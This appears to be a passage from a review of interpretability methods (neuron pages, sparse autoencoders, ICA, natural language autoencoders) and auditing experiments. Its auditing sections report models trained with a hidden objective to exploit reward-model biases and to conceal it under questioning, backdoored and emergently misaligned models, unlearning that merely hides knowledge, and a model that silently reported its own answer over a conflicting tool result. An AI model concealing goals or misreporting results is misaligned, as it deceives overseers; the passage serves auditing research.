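The second is a causal test, similar to the ablation score that OpenAI used in 2023. In an invented example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible substitute would undo 0.08 of this, a description that scored 73% would undo about 0.058. The test is demanding because a prediction that is right about the topic but wrong about the token undoes little of the increase. But it covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are most precise.

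The third test is also hard to pass with a vague description. Passing it shows that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but not that it includes everything that does. The written passages might all activate the Colorado neuron by mentioning Colorado, and a reader would not learn that tornadoes activate it too.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Pages for neurons need a different layout from pages for sparse autoencoder features, which are never negative. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, after passing the gate through a smooth function called SiLU:

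$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. For a gate of 3 or −3 and a second value of 2 or −2, the activations are:

| Gate g | Second value u | Activation a | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (open) | 2 | 5.72 | strong push along w |
| 3 (open) | −2 | −5.72 | strong push along −w |
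| −3 (closed) | 2 | −0.28 | weak push along −w |
| −3 (closed) | −2 | 0.28 | weak push along w |

The same neuron can therefore push the model in two opposite directions, possibly for unrelated reasons. A page has to show the examples for each sign separately, along with the words that $w$ and $-w$ promote.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its lead example. The neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, but on a page of top-activating examples it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron.

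The neuron's gate opens only when the activation is negative, so its useful output is $-w$. A page that sorted passages from the highest activation down would put weak, closed-gate activations first and the ones that matter last. The existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so a user who searched descriptions for the name wouldn't find the neuron.

Cammarata ran into the same problem with the Titanic neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated functions turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

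A user could test the "John" description by asking for the first name of another John, such as the Beatle Lennon, and then asking who wrote the third Gospel, which is attributed to Luke. If the description is accurate, the neuron should fire with its gate open on the first question and stay inactive on the second. Switching it off should also lower the logit for "John" on the prompts where it fires.

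### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap studied how often a neuron's output mixes concepts. They used the Jacobian lens to read the vector that a neuron adds, instead of a whole activation, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

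This figure is directly relevant to superposition. Suppose a neuron were used for both academic citations and Korean text. It has only one output vector for each sign, so if both uses had the same sign, every citation would also push the model slightly towards Korean, and other neurons would have to cancel that push. The lens should then list words for both concepts, but Shone and Dunlap rarely found such outputs.

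However, the figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The "John" neuron passes as a single concept because its two uses, for a hacking tool and an evangelist, end in the same token, though they are otherwise unrelated. A neuron with a different meaning for each sign would also pass, since it never adds both at once. The lens detects only what it can express as single words, so it could miss a second concept that has no word of its own.

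Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different depths. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Even an accurate page on a single neuron is therefore unlikely to explain how a model recalls a fact.

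The public files *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* include the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that gives cleaner readings in early layers. They cover Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in Goodfire's paper, and fitting each lens took only 25 prompts.

### The public collections

Goodfire published a neuron atlas with its companion paper, and readers can also browse Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1. Neuron Lens covers Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3 8B. The largest collection is on Neuronpedia, whose blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the new release on 9 November 2026 in "'Neuron'pedia and ICA Lens". The release has 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation belonged to a different neuron, about 85% would have none. Fully describing both signs of every neuron's activation would require over 17 million explanations.

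*Neuron Persona Library* shows only what neurons do to the output, without activating examples. Qwen3-8B was asked "Who are you?" twice for each of its 442,368 MLP neurons, once with the neuron pushed up and once with it pushed down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

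The atlas draws each layer as a square and each neuron as a dot, coloured by the category of reply. Users can show one category at a time, search the replies, or open a neuron by its layer and number. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the categories, and no person has checked them.

These replies are poor evidence about what a neuron normally does. The first push adds a vector 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is probably far more than one neuron ever contributes. If the reply is incoherent, the program retries at lower strengths and keeps the strongest coherent one. The program also adds both $w$ and $-w$, whether or not the neuron ever writes strongly in that direction. For a neuron like the one for "John", pushing up would test a direction that the model hardly uses. According to the library's notes, a neuron may also act differently on other prompts. When the makers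 reran 580 clear personas with the prompts batched in three different ways, 536 reappeared.

Neurons can also be useful without being fully understood. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their examples, descriptions and lens readings, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

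### The disagreement about sparsity

The most detailed reply to Goodfire came on 28 November from a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, so the group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

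| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The total matters more to someone who has to read the descriptions. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons over 62 layers, or about 4,600 per layer, whereas fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the dictionary of Sonnet's features left part of the variance unexplained. It also does not contradict Arora and colleagues, since explaining one answer can take far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction.

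The group also questions Goodfire's 92.2% figure, which leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and that Goodfire kept intact. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. The model is still sparse, but somewhat less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

Another objection is that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so their examples may look alike because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. It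 also hasn't tested Cammarata's 90%, though it plans to.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of Goodfire's work but asks whether it would hold on other text. People want interpretability partly so that they can anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tried. The BERT illusion is a reason to take this seriously. Goodfire's tests on a 10-billion-token corpus cover far more text, but a neuron's behaviour on rare inputs may be exactly what an auditor needs to know.

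*Neurons Speak in Ranges* provides direct evidence of polysemantic neurons. It examined several kinds of language models and found that even the neurons most relevant to a concept consistently responded to other concepts. But different concepts tended to produce different strengths of activation, with little overlap. For example, a neuron might have an activation of around 2 for one concept and around 6 for another. This is compatible with Goodfire's focus on strong activations, but not with ignoring weak ones.

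Learned features would be useful even if every neuron were easy to interpret. An MLP neuron shows one contribution to the residual stream, while a dictionary can describe the whole stream at a given point, including what attention heads have copied there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the need to save space is much greater in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting MLP weights into components found fewer active components than there were neurons. If this is right, neurons would be good units for studying what an MLP does, but researchers would still need something else to separate the concepts in the residual stream.

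### What it costs, and a cheaper alternative

Building dictionaries takes a lot of data, storage and compute. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope used 4–16 billion training tokens for each of its hundreds of autoencoders, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, and over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. A new model needs new dictionaries, and retraining a dictionary changes its features and their index numbers.

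Neurons need no extra training, and their index numbers are fixed. Fine-tuning preserves the numbering, so researchers can compare a neuron before and after. Building an explorer still requires running the model over a large body of text, saving examples of positive and negative activations, and writing descriptions. An automated describer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or about $21,000 for all 458,752 neurons. At that price, describing Neuronpedia's 8.6 million neurons would cost nearly $400,000.

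Liu and Han offer a third option, independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that finds directions from the activations themselves. The idea is that values along a random direction roughly follow a bell curve, while values along a direction that stands for a concept are near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Excess kurtosis, one measure of this difference, is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for a unit that fires at a fixed strength on 1% of tokens and is otherwise silent. ICA first rescales the activations to remove correlations, then looks for the set of directions whose values are furthest from a bell curve.

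It needs only a million activations per layer, but the standard method is unreliable on language models. On GPT-2 small, it worked for two of 12 layers. Liu and Han scaled every activation to the same length, accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, and tried fewer components where necessary. The first two changes raised the number of usable layers to ten and cut total iterations by 21.5%.

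ICA can't find more components than the activation has coordinates, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. The set is therefore easy to browse but too small to cover thousands of rare concepts. Like neuron activations, component scores can be positive or negative. In the hosted explorer, a user can enter text and see these scores with top examples. In the *ICA Lens* project page's example text about a bank, the scores rise and fall gradually over related words such as "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash", while sparse autoencoder features mostly peak on one token. To test a label, annotators wrote sentences that should activate the component and closely matched ones that should not, and revised the label if it failed.

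Liu and Han also compared ICA with public sparse autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, using GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In one test, a simple classifier has to recognise a topic or other category from a few units. ICA was competitive with the autoencoders and better than two other methods that need little compute. The other test measures whether ablating the units most relevant to one category disrupts the classifier for that category without affecting the others. ICA did better than the autoencoders when a small or moderate number of units were ablated. Side effects increased at 500 units, which is unsurprising because that is about two thirds of the maximum number of components for GPT-2 small.

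Some ICA components closely match features from a dictionary. One component in Qwen 3.5 2B, for constructions such as "either ... or", has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with its nearest feature. Many others have only moderate or weak matches, and these may be concepts that the dictionary missed or just mixtures of several concepts. Liu and Han suggest using ICA first to find the layers where a full dictionary is worthwhile.

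## Auditing experiments and user trials

Most tests of explorers check whether a description fits a unit. A harder test is whether the tool helps someone discover something new about the model. Researchers can run this test by giving a model a secret, having people or AI agents look for it, and seeing whether the tool suggests the right hypothesis. Two separate questions are whether the tool saves time over reading the model's outputs and whether other evidence confirms the hypothesis. Confirmation matters most in real audits, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

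### The hidden aim of March 2025

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, reports a blind auditing game in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden aim. The aim was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

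Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this aim. Its pretraining text included made-up documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study, which had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The researchers held back the other five to test whether the model would also act on preferences it had only read about.

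An auditor who notices chocolate in every recipe has found a symptom, but to win must find the cause that the symptoms share. Sparse autoencoders could help, but the one in the original audit was trained on text that included the made-up documents. In later tests, AI agents succeeded with an autoencoder of this kind and failed with one trained without the documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. A feature for the fictional study helps in much this way, by pointing the auditor to the made-up documents.

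Auditors could also uncover the secret without an autoencoder or any other interpretability tool, if they thought of the right trick and recognised what the model revealed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites two such tricks from the original study. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed information about reward-model biases. When it continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At the second rate, a set of 20 samples has about a 91% chance of including at least one that reveals this information.

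### A replica that doesn't confess

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and made it harder to question. Before the last stage of training, the replica sometimes described its habits and mentioned the Oxford study. The researchers then trained it on conversations designed to extract a confession, rewarding it for concealing its habits. Confessions fell to near zero, and both sampling tricks stopped working.

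They next looked for the aim with an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama, without the made-up documents:

1. They measured every feature at the token that opens the assistant's reply and added up its activations over many prompts.
2. They examined the 20 features with the highest totals.
3. One of these, feature 30277, fired in chats where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote.
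4. The same feature fired in the made-up documents on mentions of the Oxford study and on descriptions of the biases.

The fourth step connects the habits to a common cause, but it requires the documents, and the researchers knew the answer when they picked out the feature. In the unmodified Llama, feature 30277 fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text. A feature page based on that model would probably describe it as technical writing, and an auditor searching the descriptions for hidden aims would pass over it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

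### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the original Claude model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original experiment. In each run, the agent could prompt the model and use some combination of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. Neither autoencoder was trained on the made-up documents.

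The agent won if its report established that the model had learned of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their judgements of 22 reports.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% wins | 12–15% wins |
| Pretraining text only | Search worked well | No benefit |
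| All stages | Worse than with pretraining text only | More wins |

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the reply. Some descriptions, most often those of the token that starts the assistant's turn, referred to the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

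The NLA therefore suggested the right hypothesis more often than the other tools, but still rarely. If an agent has a 13% chance of winning each run, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of ten reports is right. But most of the ten will miss the cause, and in a real audit nobody would know which report to believe.

When the agent could search only the pretraining text, it often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. When it could search data from every stage, it assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA was most useful when the agent had no documents to search or looked in the wrong place. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The results are win rates, so they don't show whether an NLA saves an investigator time.

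Some design choices in the experiment favoured the NLA. The researchers added a clause to the grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals. The older rubric had undervalued such evidence, so the change is reasonable, but it helps the tool that produces the most of it. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the general concept, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

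The part of the NLA that writes the descriptions also began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the NLA brought out this knowledge. A true lead is useful to an auditor whatever its source, but a description that names the Oxford study is weaker evidence that the activation at that token represented the study.

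All of these results concern one hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. Its 56 models cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which they don't reveal when asked. Its auditing agent can use different sets of tools, so researchers can compare the tools across these behaviours.

### Two cases from a real audit

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, to investigate a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one such transcript, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

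The researchers counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, each involving a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently from early on, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to keep representing the user as someone who was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that this came from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

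This is the most convincing success in the NLA work because the researchers could test the hypothesis by checking a prediction about something outside the activations. The outputs alone showed that the model switched languages but revealed little about why. Searching for training examples with mismatched languages might have found the fault just as quickly, but only if someone had thought to do it.

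In the other case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

A different method, an attribution graph, also supported this account of the arithmetic. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph provides much less evidence about that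 claim.

### Neurons before and after finetuning

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model, using models with three kinds of trained behaviour. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The third kind came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

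Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and developed auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. This could be a large advantage over reading outputs for finding backdoors, since someone can read thousands of ordinary replies without ever using the trigger. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions written for the base model should often remain useful.

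The comparison requires the base model, which an outside auditor may not have. The test models may also be unusually easy to audit. Narrow finetuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text, and simple comparisons can reveal the subject of the training. A hidden aim that emerged gradually from broad training might leave a much fainter trace.

The same study examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers usually judge it by the model's outputs, such as lower accuracy on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. In this case, an auditor who relied on the test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

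### Too many features in one transcript

An auditor often starts with a worrying transcript and wants to know which features were active in it. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call this analysis unwieldy in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026. A sparse autoencoder gives a separate set of features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations. Many of these concern syntax or word choice, which rarely matter for safety.

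Their remedy is to average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an autoencoder on the averages:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token reply has 20,000 activations to read, compared with 50 for a turn-averaged autoencoder with the same sparsity.

The researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder and a turn-averaged one on activations from the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as it processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations. In one test conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest features from the ordinary autoencoder concern digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerns wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor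 wants to know.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both sets of features. It picked the right turn from ten 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% of the time with the turn-averaged ones. Ordinary features often identify exact words, which makes this task easy. When asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

These tests measure how well the features summarise a turn, not whether they help auditors find problems faster or more often, though a list 400 times shorter should at least take less time to read. Averaging also hides brief events. If a feature's direction has a strength of 10 on one token out of 400 and is absent elsewhere, its average is only 0.025. A momentary sign of deception could disappear from the summary, so an auditor may still need the ordinary features to check suspicious-looking passages. Anthropic presents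 the work as preliminary.

### A personality chart for chatbot users

The auditors in these experiments were researchers or AI agents, but two trials from the MIT Media Lab gave ordinary chatbot users a display of internal activations. Both trials had a comparison group, unlike the studies of SAEfarer and ConceptViz.

The display is much simpler than a feature page. Each trait has a direction $v$, which for empathy is the difference between a model's average activations on empathetic and unempathetic replies. In the later trial, the score for an activation $a$ is

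$$s = \frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

so if $v$ is (2, 0) and $a$ is (1, 3), the score is 0.5. After rescaling, a circular chart shows the scores as wedges of different lengths.

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote instructions for the chatbot and predicted its traits, then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise the instructions. About half saw the chart before chatting, while the others saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

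Participants' predictions correlated with the scores but differed significantly from them on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but they revised their instructions about as often as the others, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour.

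They did report more trust in the chatbot afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because the change in trust during the session didn't differ significantly between the groups. Raising trust would be worrying, because the trial found no sign that users got better at anticipating problems.

One participant's experience was more encouraging. The participant had asked for honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and the chatbot then gave false information. This single case can't show how often the chart correctly signals a problem.

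### A chart that follows the conversation

The second trial, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 participants and a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- 81 people again had no chart.
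- 85 saw a fixed chart, which the researchers had calculated from the chatbot's instructions.
- 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and a cue that marked the largest change.

Before and after each chat, participants rated the chatbot on six traits. The main measure was the typical gap between their ratings after the chat and the model's average scores during it:

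$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

In the first chat, talking to the model didn't bring people closer to the scores. Their error rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.64 after it for a chatbot with ordinary assistant instructions, and from 0.63 to 0.69 for one that could play any character.

In the second chat, people with either chart had an error 0.36 standard deviations lower than people without one. The changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations on the main measure, but the difference was not significant when the researchers compared the ratings with the model's scores at the start or end of the chat. The benefit came mostly from chats with the role-playing chatbot.

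People without a chart also became more confident that they could predict the model, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while those with a chart didn't. Karny and colleagues suggest that the chart limits overconfidence. This is plausible, but comparing the two groups' changes directly would give stronger evidence than finding a significant rise in one group and not in the other. All the groups chatted for the same length of time, so the trial doesn't show whether the chart saves time.

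The larger problem is that the main measure uses the display's own scores as the truth. People who saw those scores gave ratings closer to them, which partly shows that they could read the chart. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not copy a single reading. But someone could roughly average the chart's changing readings without understanding the model any better.

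One participant in that group asked for advice on making friends and ignored the chart. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the maximum empathy rating of 1, while the model's average empathy score was −0.38. Even if their ratings had matched the scores on the other five traits, this disagreement would give an error of 0.56. The replies did read as supportive, so the participant may have judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly, and the score may have been wrong.

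Another participant, who had the fixed chart, found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" although the chart showed slight empathy. The model's hidden score had fallen to −0.65 when the conversation turned to personal finance, so the participant's judgement from the replies was more accurate than the outdated chart.

The researchers checked the scores before the trial. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write instructions meant to produce each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the intended level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores. Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on average. These checks support the scores for chatbots with explicit instructions about a trait, but they don't show that the scores are accurate in an ordinary conversation about friendship or savings. Independent readers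 could rate the participants' transcripts without seeing the chart, and the researchers could then test whether participants with the chart came closer to those ratings.

Neuronpedia announced a tool from a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, Drift Calibrator, on 15 October 2026 and labelled it interface research.
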